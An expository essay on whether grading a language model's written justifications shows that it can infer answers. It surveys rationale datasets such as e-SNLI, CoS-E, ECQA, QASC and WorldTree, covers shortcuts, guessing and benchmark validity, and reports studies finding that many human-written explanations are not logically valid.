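# Answers with Reasons: Whether a Written Justification Tests a Model's Ability to Infer

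## Questions annotated with an answer and a reason

Researchers test language models mostly by asking questions with known answers. Some question sets also include a written reason for each answer, and some tests require the model to give its own reason, which a person or another model then grades. People who grade reasons hope to learn whether the model can work out what follows from the information it was given, because a model can give the right answer without being able to do this.

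Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) published more than half a million items of this kind in *e-SNLI*. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one item, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The right answer is contradiction, and the reason, written by a crowdworker, is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

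A model that answers "contradiction" here may have connected the stick with the hands, or it may have guessed, with one chance in three of being right. It may also have used a regularity in the dataset, where words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in the second sentences of contradictions. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program that never saw the first sentence got 67% of the labels right. The label is the same in all these cases, but the written reason might differ, since a program that has not read the first sentence has no information about the stick.

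A cue like "nobody" is a shortcut because it yields the right answer without the inference the question's author intended. A rationale, or justification, is the text someone gives to support an answer, from one sentence to a long chain of steps. The reference rationale is the one stored with the question. The tester wants to assess inferential competence, the ability to work out what follows from given information across the range of cases that call for the same inference.

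### The forms a rationale takes

The simplest rationale is a set of marked words. If a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous", an annotator might mark those two words as the reason for the label "negative". Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets with textual explanations and called this form a highlight. They say a valid highlight must be sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone reasonably indicate the label. Highlights work for film reviews, but an annotator cannot mark the absence of an insult in a harmless comment, and no word in the stick item states that holding something takes a hand.

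A test can instead list several candidate reasons and have the model pick one, as *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) does with 290,000 questions about film scenes. For the stick item, the list might include "holding a stick takes at least one hand" and "people who walk away have usually put things down".

A reason written in free text can supply information that the text leaves out. For the CoS-E dataset, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected short reasons for the answers to everyday multiple-choice questions, as described in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. One question asks what made a drunk man hard to understand. The options are lower standards, slurred speech and falling down, and the recorded reason is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

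Dataset builders decide how much a reason should contain. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with "air" as the right option, CoS-E gives the reason "A frisbee floats on air." In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (2021), Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues rewrote the reasons for about 11,000 of these questions to create a dataset called ECQA. Their annotators first listed facts for the right option (a frisbee is a disc made for skimming through the air) and against the wrong ones (it can be in a park at any time, and on a roof or in a tree only after play), then turned the list into a paragraph. The average length rose from about 7 words to about 50. Three judges compared the two versions on 100 questions and preferred the longer one overall in 92% of cases. The main gain here is that the longer version gives a reason against "park", an option that a reader could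 otherwise defend.

Some datasets skip the paragraph and store the linked facts themselves. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *QASC*, ask what differential heating of air can be harnessed for. The answer is electricity production, and the rationale is a pair of facts: this heating produces wind, and wind is used for producing electricity. They write the pattern as

r_S(x, y) ∧ r_L(y, z) ⇒ r_Q(x, z)

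where x is the heating, z is electricity production, and y is the bridging term, wind. The three relations are "produces", "used for" and "harnessed for". The question mentions neither wind nor the relation "produces", so a model has to come up with both. The arrow is no law of logic, either. It holds because of what these particular relations mean, and a model needs common sense to see which pairs of facts combine and which do not. Other explanations are longer. Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018), in *WorldTree*, built "explanation graphs", sets of sentences linked by shared words, for about 1,680 elementary science questions. In the second version of that corpus an explanation has six facts on average and sometimes as many as sixteen, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

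Mathematics and physics questions call for a derivation. In an algebra problem from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), two trains running in opposite directions pass a man on a platform in 27 and 17 seconds, and pass each other in 23 seconds. The task is to find the ratio of their speeds. If the speeds are x and y metres per second, the trains are 27x and 17y metres long. To pass each other, they cover their combined length at their combined speed, so (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23. This gives 4x = 6y, so the ratio is 3/2.

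Testers now also ask models to give reasons with their answers. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked through 79 expert-level physics questions in numbered steps and put the final answer in a box. The numbering lets a grader point to the step where a solution goes wrong.

### How the datasets came about

The train problem comes from an early large collection of about 100,000 problems. Its builders took some 34,000 from websites with practice questions for graduate admission tests and paid crowdworkers to write variations on them. They wanted the rationales mainly for training. A program that learns from questions and answers alone has to search through an enormous number of possible calculations, and the intermediate steps in a rationale narrow the search. But *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* also notes that examiners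 require such rationales from students as a demonstration of understanding, which is the same idea behind grading a model's reasons.

Over the next four years crowdworkers wrote most of the new rationales, and they usually knew the answer before they started. Workers for Camburu and colleagues saw both sentences and the label, marked the words they considered essential, and then wrote a sentence that reused at least half of them. Rajani and colleagues showed their workers the question, the options and the correct choice, and asked why that choice was the most appropriate. Software rejected reasons of fewer than four words. This procedure produces a defence of a given answer rather than a record of how somebody reached it.

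Khot and colleagues reversed the order, having workers find the reason before writing the question. Each worker received one science fact and searched a corpus of 17 million sentences for a second fact that would combine with it. The worker then merged the two, dropped the term that joined them, and wrote a question. The answer therefore follows from the reason by construction, at least in the worker's judgement. Five other workers then tried each question, and the researchers discarded any that two or more of them got wrong or found unanswerable.

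More recent datasets draw on experts. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors had to submit a detailed rationale with every question, but rationales don't affect the exam's score. The prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and an automatic judge checks only whether the answer matches the key. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, has used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge for its public leaderboard. Phan and colleagues also rejected "explain why" questions, saying that nobody could grade them reliably, and told reviewers that they need not verify a rationale if doing so would take more than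 five minutes.

This is a reasonable choice for an exam that has to score many models cheaply and in the same way, but it means that the best-known expert exam includes a reason for each question and never uses it to score a model.

Other builders have since put more work into the rationales. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 experts spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality checks, which left 449 problems, each with a human-verified chain of reasoning. The rationales in *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad-level problems that each involve several images, began as language-model drafts. Annotators with experience of such competitions then checked and corrected the drafts while able to see the correct answers. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) notes that reasoning benchmarks increasingly include human-written rationales, and gives the usual reason, which is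 that a correct answer does not establish that the steps leading to it are valid.

### What a stored rationale is for

People use stored rationales for training models, for documenting the answer key and for grading. These uses make quite different demands on the text.

A rationale used in training only has to improve the model's performance. Rajani and colleagues first trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on the questions alone, and it got 63.8% of their development questions right. Adding the human reasons during training raised this to 65.5%. Using reasons generated by a second model instead, both in training and at test time, raised it to 72.6%. They acknowledged that many of the human reasons were still noisy after their checks, but found them good enough for this purpose.

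They also gave BERT the human reasons at test time, and its accuracy rose to 89.8%. When BERT saw only the reason and the options, without the question, its accuracy was still 84.5%. The scores were this high because the people who wrote the reasons had seen the right answer, and 58% of the reasons contained it. Rajani and colleagues called this an unfair setting and offered the figures only as an upper bound. The figures are a warning for anyone who wants to grade reasons, because a text can greatly help a model pick the right option without containing much of an inference.

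Rationales that serve as documentation are for the people who maintain the test, and no model needs to see them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions of the expert exam and used the rationales to help find errors in the answer key. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of proposals the target should accept if the same model plays both roles. The chance of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and P_target/P_draft, and with identical models the two probabilities are equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The key gave an answer below 1, which the rationale explained by small numerical differences between the hardware routines that the two roles use. This explanation showed that the question writer had confused a property of the algorithm with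 a quirk of its implementation, and the auditors would have had much less evidence of that from the key alone.

Zhai and colleagues point out that standard scoring uses only the problem and the answer, so an error in the rationale alone does not affect any model's score. Such an error can affect scores when a grader compares the model's reasons with the stored rationale.

*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes rationales for grading. Each task comes with an expert's chain of inference, which is hidden from the model, and a note describing the usual wrong answer. In a task about a short seller, an investor who profits when a company's share price falls, models tend to draft a detailed factual rebuttal on the company's behalf. The expert's note explains that the short seller is counting on this and has a reply ready. A grader with the note can check whether the model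 saw the point it needed to see, as well as whether its memo reads well.

### The argument for grading reasons

Three properties of a rationale are easy to run together. It is sound if its statements are true and the answer follows from them, allowing for obvious unstated premises. A plausible rationale is one that readers find convincing, whether or not it is sound. And a faithful rationale reports what actually produced the model's answer. With these terms, the case for grading reasons runs as follows:

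1. A model can get the right answer without making the inference.
2. The reference rationales are sound.
3. A model that lacks the competence would usually fail to give a sound rationale.
4. The reason that the model states is the one that produced its answer.
5. Graders can tell sound rationales from merely fluent ones.

Therefore a passing rationale is evidence of inferential competence, beyond the evidence that the right answer already provides.

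"Evidence" here means only that a model with the competence is more likely to pass than one that got the answer some other way.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, but without premise 1 the grade would add nothing. Camburu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on both premises. They trained a small network to label items from the second sentence alone, and it labelled 66 of the first 100 test items correctly. They then trained the same kind of network to write reasons from the second sentence alone. It scored about 7 out of 100 by their own marking, which gave partial credit.

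Some of that gap exists only because writing a sentence is harder than choosing among three labels. A fairer comparison is with similar networks that saw both sentences. One got 80 of the same 100 labels right, and another scored about 50 on its reasons. Hiding the first sentence therefore lowered the number of correct labels by 14 and the score for reasons by about 43 points. At least for these networks, the shortcut helped much less with explaining than with answering. But they were small and had learned to explain from a single dataset. A current model has read vastly more explanations and may well be able to write a good one for an inference it could not have drawn.

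Premise 2 matters most when the grader works from the reference rationale. It is not a safe assumption. Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 10% in a sample of their own, and among the exam questions that Zhai and colleagues could not certify as written, invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. A grader who judges each argument on its merits doesn't need a reference, but depends more on premise 5. If graders pass any plausible argument, a fluent model without the competence will pass about as often as one that has it, so the grade is no evidence of an ability to infer.

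The conclusion does not need premise 4. A student might guess the answer to the train problem, then work out the derivation when the teacher asks why. The derivation doesn't show how the student got the answer, but it is good evidence that the student can do this kind of algebra. The same is true of a model's justification. Premise 4 is needed for claims about how the model reached a particular answer, such as whether it said "contradiction" because of the stick or because of the word "empty-handed".

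## What inferential competence is and how far a right answer shows it

Inferential competence is the ability to work out what follows from given information, and it covers a range of problems. For example, if the three times in the train problem change to 40, 10 and 20 seconds, a student who understands the method will find that the ratio of the speeds is 1/2, while one who memorised the first solution will probably be stuck.

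What follows from a statement depends on the standard of inference. If a neighbour says "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn", you will probably conclude that you won't be paid unless you mow it, but that does not follow in textbook logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but matched everyday reasoning much less well where the two differ. Whether that weaker match counts as a lack of competence depends on which standard the tester had in mind.

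The word "inference" also has a statistical meaning, the step from sample data to a generalisation. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) recommends it as a more sober word than "reasoning" for what language models do. But every prediction a model makes is an inference in that sense, including a lucky guess, so the statistical meaning doesn't help distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the model worked out.

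### Right answers without the inference

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) discusses a school science question about which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. A model can infer the answer from the facts that engines burn fuel and that burning releases heat. It can also pick the engine because its training data included a textbook that gave engines as an example, or this very question with its answer. It can guess, with one chance in four of being right. Or it can use a shortcut, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did when the researchers showed it the options without the question. It chose the engine because the other three things belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass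 bottle as the odd one out.

Knowing the fact is the hardest of these to separate from inferring it, because every inference uses some knowledge. Even the model that infers the answer has to know that engines burn fuel. The relevant difference is whether it had stored the conclusion or worked it out, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing the facts, such as by describing an imaginary substance that heats up in water and asking which of four imaginary machines would get hot.

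Models can do surprisingly well without seeing the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% right from the options alone on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% on MMMU Pro, a set of ten-option questions about images, with both the image and the question withheld. But crude cues don't explain all of this success. Balepur and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that some had tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, these reconstructions matched the original 83% of the time when the final answer was right, and 9% when it was wrong. A model that reconstructs the question still has to answer it, and may well make the intended inference to do so. A high score without the question is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many right answers came from shortcuts.

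### What guessing adds to a score

Blind guessing is easier to correct for. Suppose each question has four options, and a model can infer the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It gets the 40% right, plus a quarter of the other 60%, which makes 55%. It inferred only 40/55 of its right answers, or about 73%. In general, a model that infers a share c of the answers and otherwise guesses among k options has an expected score of

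c + (1 − c)/k

and the share of its right answers that it inferred is c divided by this score.

Teachers have long dealt with this by negative marking, one of several schemes that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies to language models. A wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points, so a blind guess scores zero on average. In the example, the model gains 55 points per hundred questions and loses 45/3 = 15, leaving 40, which is exactly the share it inferred.

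The correction fails once the model has a shortcut. If a model can really answer 40% of the questions and some cue lets it rule out two wrong options on each of the rest, it scores 70%, and negative marking lowers this only to 60%. Repeating the question has the same weakness. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options would get ten out of ten about once in ten million attempts, but a model that always picks the odd one out might do it every time.

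### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a model reads that a triangle has a right angle between sides of 5 and 12, recalls Pythagoras' theorem, and immediately answers that the third side is 13. This is an inference if the model applies the theorem where its conditions hold and not elsewhere. If the angle is 60 degrees, the third side is √109, or about 10.4, and a model that still answers 13 has only recalled a familiar triangle. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, draw a similar line for addition. A model with a general procedure is competent, even if no human adds that way, but a model with a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it can't handle a sum missing from the table. On this view, it doesn't matter how quickly the model answers or how many steps it writes down.

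A model that is right on one item but wrong on a reworded version is harder to judge. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, wrote 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, is it true that they might be there? Asking instead whether it is false changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on the "yes" questions and the "no" questions, so a model that always says "yes" gets zero. Only 9 of the 29 models, most of them open-weight, beat chance. A correct "yes" from one of the other 20 is poor evidence that the model followed the logic.

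But people fail reworded items too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table, it is more likely to get colder, and both people and models often missed this. Average accuracy was 71% for people, 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. People in a second group tended to repeat a mistake when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain the errors. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns.

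It would be odd to say that these people cannot infer what happens to soup, so it seems better to treat competence as a matter of degree, over a range of cases that the tester has to specify. The tester should lower the estimate of competence a little for one failed rewording, but a lot for failure on nearly every question whose answer is "no".

Finally, a model might work out that 4x = 6y in the train problem and then write the ratio as 2/3. An automatic check would mark the answer wrong, but someone who read the derivation would see that the model had made the inference and slipped in reporting it. Grading the reason helps the model here by revealing its competence.

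### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists separate competence from performance, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats on an exam performs well without competence, while a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers are quick to suspect language models of performing well without competence but rarely consider that a competent model might perform badly.

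Something like the panic occurs in models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared harder and easier ways of testing the same ability. A model may do badly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, yet assign a higher probability to the correct sentence. The gap between the two kinds of test was largest for small models. Lack of computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". Its top answer was "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.

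An appeal to hidden competence could excuse any failure, so it needs a test. The best test is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the model then succeeds, as the glow-stick model did. A less settled case involves letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models that were good at these puzzles did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as a sign that the models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a software tool. If so, models with such a tool should do well on the shuffled puzzles.

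### Whether failures show that the ability is missing

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a common argument against crediting models with mental abilities. According to this argument, a model with a given ability should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails on one, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this reasoning can be good but think people often apply it too quickly.

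One example is the trouble models had counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the failure has more to do with how it receives the word than with how it reasons. Another example is the riddle in which a boy's father has just died and a surgeon cannot operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". Models gave the stock answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

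These comparisons show that a single failure doesn't prove a model lacks the ability to infer, but they don't show that the model has it. A model that gives the stock answer to the altered riddle has not made the inference on that occasion. If it did the same with most altered riddles, its success on the original would be little evidence that it can infer.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, also reach a sceptical conclusion, but by a different argument. They distinguish inferences from associations by what can change them. If you were sick after eating a certain fish, its smell may nauseate you even after you learn that the cause was poison. Repeated exposure might weaken that association, but reasons have no effect on it. An inference does respond to reasons, so if you conclude from a wet street that it has rained, you will drop that conclusion when you hear that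 a cleaning truck has just passed. They argue that training changes a model only in the ways that change associations. Further training text weakens old links between words, and human ratings reward or punish outputs. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that models, if they think at all, probably only associate.

The argument looks weakest on conversation, because a model told about the cleaning truck may well withdraw its claim about rain. Gottlieb and colleagues call this the trickiest case, but deny that conversation is a rational way of changing the model's transitions. Some philosophers would also reject the sharp division, including Cameron Buckner, who treats inference as a refined form of association. The argument is about the kind of process inside the model, and someone who wants to know whether the model will draw the right conclusion from new information can leave that question open.

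### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark, which 29 experts then assessed. Reasoning was a common target, at 18.5% of the total.

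Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 81.3% of the papers, at least part of the scoring relied on exact matches with a stored answer, which cannot distinguish an inferred answer from a recalled or guessed one. These figures involve some judgement. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

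Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, as a worked example, and consider it a generally valid test of maths at that level. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into their training data. Anyone who treats a GSM8K score as a measure of general logical reasoning needs a further argument.

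Comparing scores across benchmarks can also test their validity. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and a test of knowledge should rank them somewhat differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks and could not separate reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks. A single underlying ability predicted the models' answers about as well as two did. They caution that one general ability may drive performance on many tests, so this overlap doesn't prove that the tests are bad.

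A second finding, more relevant to graded reasons, is that a shared scoring method predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138) across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Benchmarks in which a language model judges free text mostly formed their own group. Tests that grade rationales often use such a judge, so two of them could rank models similarly because they share a scoring method, even if neither measures inference well.

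### The dispute over machine reasoning in 2026

Few people now deny that models can solve hard problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an old question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A year earlier, Apple researchers had argued in "The Illusion of Thinking" that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once problems pass a certain level of complexity. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) replied in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that experimental artefacts confounded this conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames the result on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have it.

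The remaining dispute is mostly about how models get their answers. Bubeck says that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". On his account, a model has absorbed enough worked solutions to assemble a plausible new one, usually without having learned the general method. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose study found models using surface shortcuts on visual puzzles, agrees that reasoning models work, but she wants them to be right for the right reason so that people can trust them where nobody can easily check the result.

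Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. This is close to the definition of inferential competence, and it makes part of the dispute testable. A model that relies on approximate retrieval has the competence if retrieval works across a wide range of cases, including ones unlike the training data. If Kambhampati is right, models should fail more often as problems become less like familiar examples, and researchers can test this without first settling what goes on inside the model.

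Machine-checked proofs are among the best evidence that models can infer. In a proof language such as Lean, a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a fluent but faulty argument cannot pass. If the theorem is new, the model cannot have memorised the whole proof, and it would not find a long proof by blind guessing. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but the check does not otherwise depend on graders who might be fooled.

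A checked proof doesn't show how reliable the model is by itself. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of passing the checker, and a system makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The system would almost always prove theorems of this difficulty, even though 99 in 100 of the model's unchecked proofs would be faulty. A 1% success rate on long, new proofs would still be real evidence of competence, but a poor basis for trusting the model's unchecked arguments. This worry applies to systems built around a checker, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. It applies less to the unit distance proof, which, according to Bubeck, came from the model's own chain of thought.

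One proof also does not show how broad the competence is. To estimate its breadth, researchers need to know how many comparable problems the model attempted and failed, and they need evidence from outside mathematics, where premises often go unstated. Lean could check the argument about the adult with the stick once someone had written down that holding a stick takes a hand, but a person or another model would still have to judge whether that premise is true and obvious enough to leave out.

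## What makes a one-sentence justification a sound argument

Premise 2 in the argument for grading reasons is that the reference rationales are sound. To test it, we need a clearer idea of what a good reason is, and dataset builders have defined this somewhat differently. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted each ECQA rationale to include every fact needed to explain the answer, show why the other options are wrong, leave out anything irrelevant or already in the question, and read as coherent prose. *COPA-SSE* (2022), which presents another collection of commonsense explanations, requires only the smallest set of relevant commonsense statements that links the question to the answer. It calls this a working definition, since people still disagree about what makes an explanation good.

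Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, philosophers who study everyday arguments, proposed a similar list: the reasons for a claim should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair reviews 30 years of criticism and argues that the criteria still have a place, though in much-modified roles. Allen (2013) contrasts Trudy Govier's view of acceptability, that the audience must be able to accept a premise reasonably, with the view that a premise must be true. Acceptability makes sense if the aim is to persuade someone, but a test of inference needs truth, because otherwise many merely plausible rationales would count as sound. In practice, though, graders can only check a statement against their own beliefs and their sources.

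### Reasons that are good in one way and bad in another

One CoS-E question asks where a cheap book will be found. The options are a bookstore, a classroom, a discount store, a school room and a bedside table, and the right answer is the discount store. Someone might defend that answer with any of these sentences:

- "Books are made of paper." This is true but irrelevant.
- "Shops sell books." This is true and relevant, but it supports the bookstore just as well, so it is not sufficient.
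- "Only discount stores ever have cheap books." This would rule out every other option, but it is false.
- "Discount stores charge less than other shops." This is roughly true, and it supports the answer if we add that discount stores stock books. It also counts against the bookstore, though a cheap book could still be lying on a bedside table.
- "A cheap book will be found in a discount store." This only restates the answer.

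The restatement is the hardest of these to catch with logic alone, because every statement follows from itself. A restated answer passes any purely logical test, but it doesn't help someone who doubts the answer.

Real rationales also mix strengths and faults. Another CoS-E question asks for a Spanish-speaking North American country with great coffee, and the stored reason is that Mexico is a large coffee producer. That is relevant, but a country can grow a lot of coffee without serving it well. The decisive fact is that Mexico is the only country listed, since the other options are a coffee shop, a diner, a kitchen and a canteen. An ECQA question asks where adults use glue sticks, with "office" as the answer. Its rationale rules out the other options, but partly on the grounds that "Adults don't go to classroom and school", which is false of teachers.

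### Testing whether the answer follows

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true. Validity is the part of soundness that people can check most rigorously. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) introduces a procedure for checking validity, called Explanation Entailment Verification, and applies it to human-written explanations from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree.

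In one WorldTree item, the task is to identify the bean plant trait that environmental changes do not affect. The options are leaf color, seed type, bean production and plant height, and the right answer is seed type. The stored explanation has six parts: seed type is an inherited characteristic; inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones; an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics; a plant is an organism; a bean plant is a plant; and "trait" is a synonym of "characteristic".

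The annotator first turns the item into premises and a conclusion. The premises come from the explanation, and the annotator forms the conclusion by filling the gap in the question with the right answer. For the bean plant question, the conclusion is that changes in the plant's environment do not affect its seed type. For an e-SNLI item, the premises are the explanation and the first sentence of the pair, and the conclusion is the second sentence.

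Next, the annotator translates everything into logic. Valentino and colleagues use a detailed notation in which each verb stands for an event with an agent and an object, but a simpler one is enough to show the problem. For any characteristic w of a bean plant, let

- I(w) mean that w is inherited,
- A(w) mean that w is acquired,
- E(w) mean that the environment affects w, and
- C(w) mean that changes in the environment affect w.

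Writing s for seed type, the explanation gives three premises:

I(s)

I(w) → ¬A(w)

A(w) → E(w)

The conclusion is ¬C(s). The remaining facts, about plants, organisms and synonyms, only ensure that these general statements apply to bean plants.

The annotator then checks whether the conclusion follows. Seed type is inherited, so it is not acquired. But the premise A(w) → E(w) covers only acquired characteristics, so the environment might affect inherited ones too. The argument needs the reverse, E(w) → A(w), meaning that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues accept this as a charitable reading, because everyday generalisations are often vague about direction. From this reading it follows that the environment does not affect seed type, or ¬E(s). The question is about *changes* in the environment, so the argument also needs C(w) → E(w), meaning that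 if changes in the environment affect a trait, the environment affects it. The explanation omits this plausible premise, so the annotator classes the item as "missing plausible premise".

Even the repaired argument may not be sound. It relies on the schoolbook simplification that an inherited characteristic is never an acquired one. Gregor Mendel based his laws of inheritance partly on the heights of pea plants. If plant height counts as inherited, the same argument implies that the environment does not affect height either, which would make a wrong option correct. The procedure cannot detect this problem because it does not test whether the premises are true.

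The other four classes are:

- **Valid and non-redundant.** A woman is playing the violin, so a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation is "A violin is an instrument."
- **Valid, but with redundant premises.** Four people are bandaging a head wound, so people are bandaging an injured head. The explanation just repeats this.
- **Logical error.** A QASC explanation supports the answer that chordates are vertebrates by noting that both have a closed circulatory system. Earthworms have one too, and they are not vertebrates. The answer is also the wrong way round, since vertebrates are one group of chordates.
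- **No discernible argument.** Another QASC explanation is meant to show that plants require animals for reproduction. It consists of the facts that plants need seed dispersal and that animals "probably" disperse seeds. Wind could do this as well, so the need for animals does not follow.

Valentino and colleagues drew 100 items from each dataset, using only entailment items from e-SNLI, and two researchers in the field classified them. The results, in percent, were as follows:

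| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 12 | 18 | 31 | 20 |
| Valid, but redundant | 27 | 8 | 31 | 22 |
| Missing plausible premise | 39 | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| Logical error | 6 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| No discernible argument | 16 | 35 | 10 | 20 |

On average, only 42% of the explanations were valid, and about half of those contained something redundant. QASC had the highest share of invalid explanations, at 75%. Valentino and colleagues suggest that this is partly because QASC limits each explanation to two facts, when many of the questions need more.

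These percentages are rough. The two annotators chose the same class for about 72% of the items they both examined. The published figures also correspond to fractions of 49 or 51 items rather than 100 (12.24%, for example, is 6/49), so they seem to rest on about half the intended sample. A figure for a single dataset could easily be off by ten percentage points. An error of that size would not change the broad finding that many explanations that read well are not valid arguments.

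The annotators also marked a multiple-choice item as lacking contrast if more than one option was plausible and the explanation gave no reason to prefer the right one. They marked 27% of the WorldTree items and 49% of the QASC items. QASC's builders generated many of the wrong options automatically, and some of these were reasonable answers. For instance, the question about plant reproduction also lists energy, nutrients and sunlight.

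### Premises that people leave out

Strict validity may be an unfair standard, because people rarely state every premise of an argument. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of arguing that you should take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. If r is the forecast and u is taking the umbrella, u does not follow from r alone. It follows once we add r → u, a premise ordinary listeners don't need to hear. If we accept every explanation that lacks only a plausible premise, the average in Valentino and colleagues' study rises from 42% to 68%. This is the fairer figure for premise 2, since a sound rationale may leave obvious premises unstated, but about a third of the explanations still fail.

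Someone has to decide which premises are obvious, though, because adding a premise can make any argument valid. For example, "It is Tuesday, so you should take an umbrella" becomes valid if we add "If it is Tuesday, you should take an umbrella." *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore treats logical entailment only as a mechanical check that nothing is missing. It limits what an annotator may add by using argumentation schemes, which are recognised patterns such as arguing from an expert's opinion.

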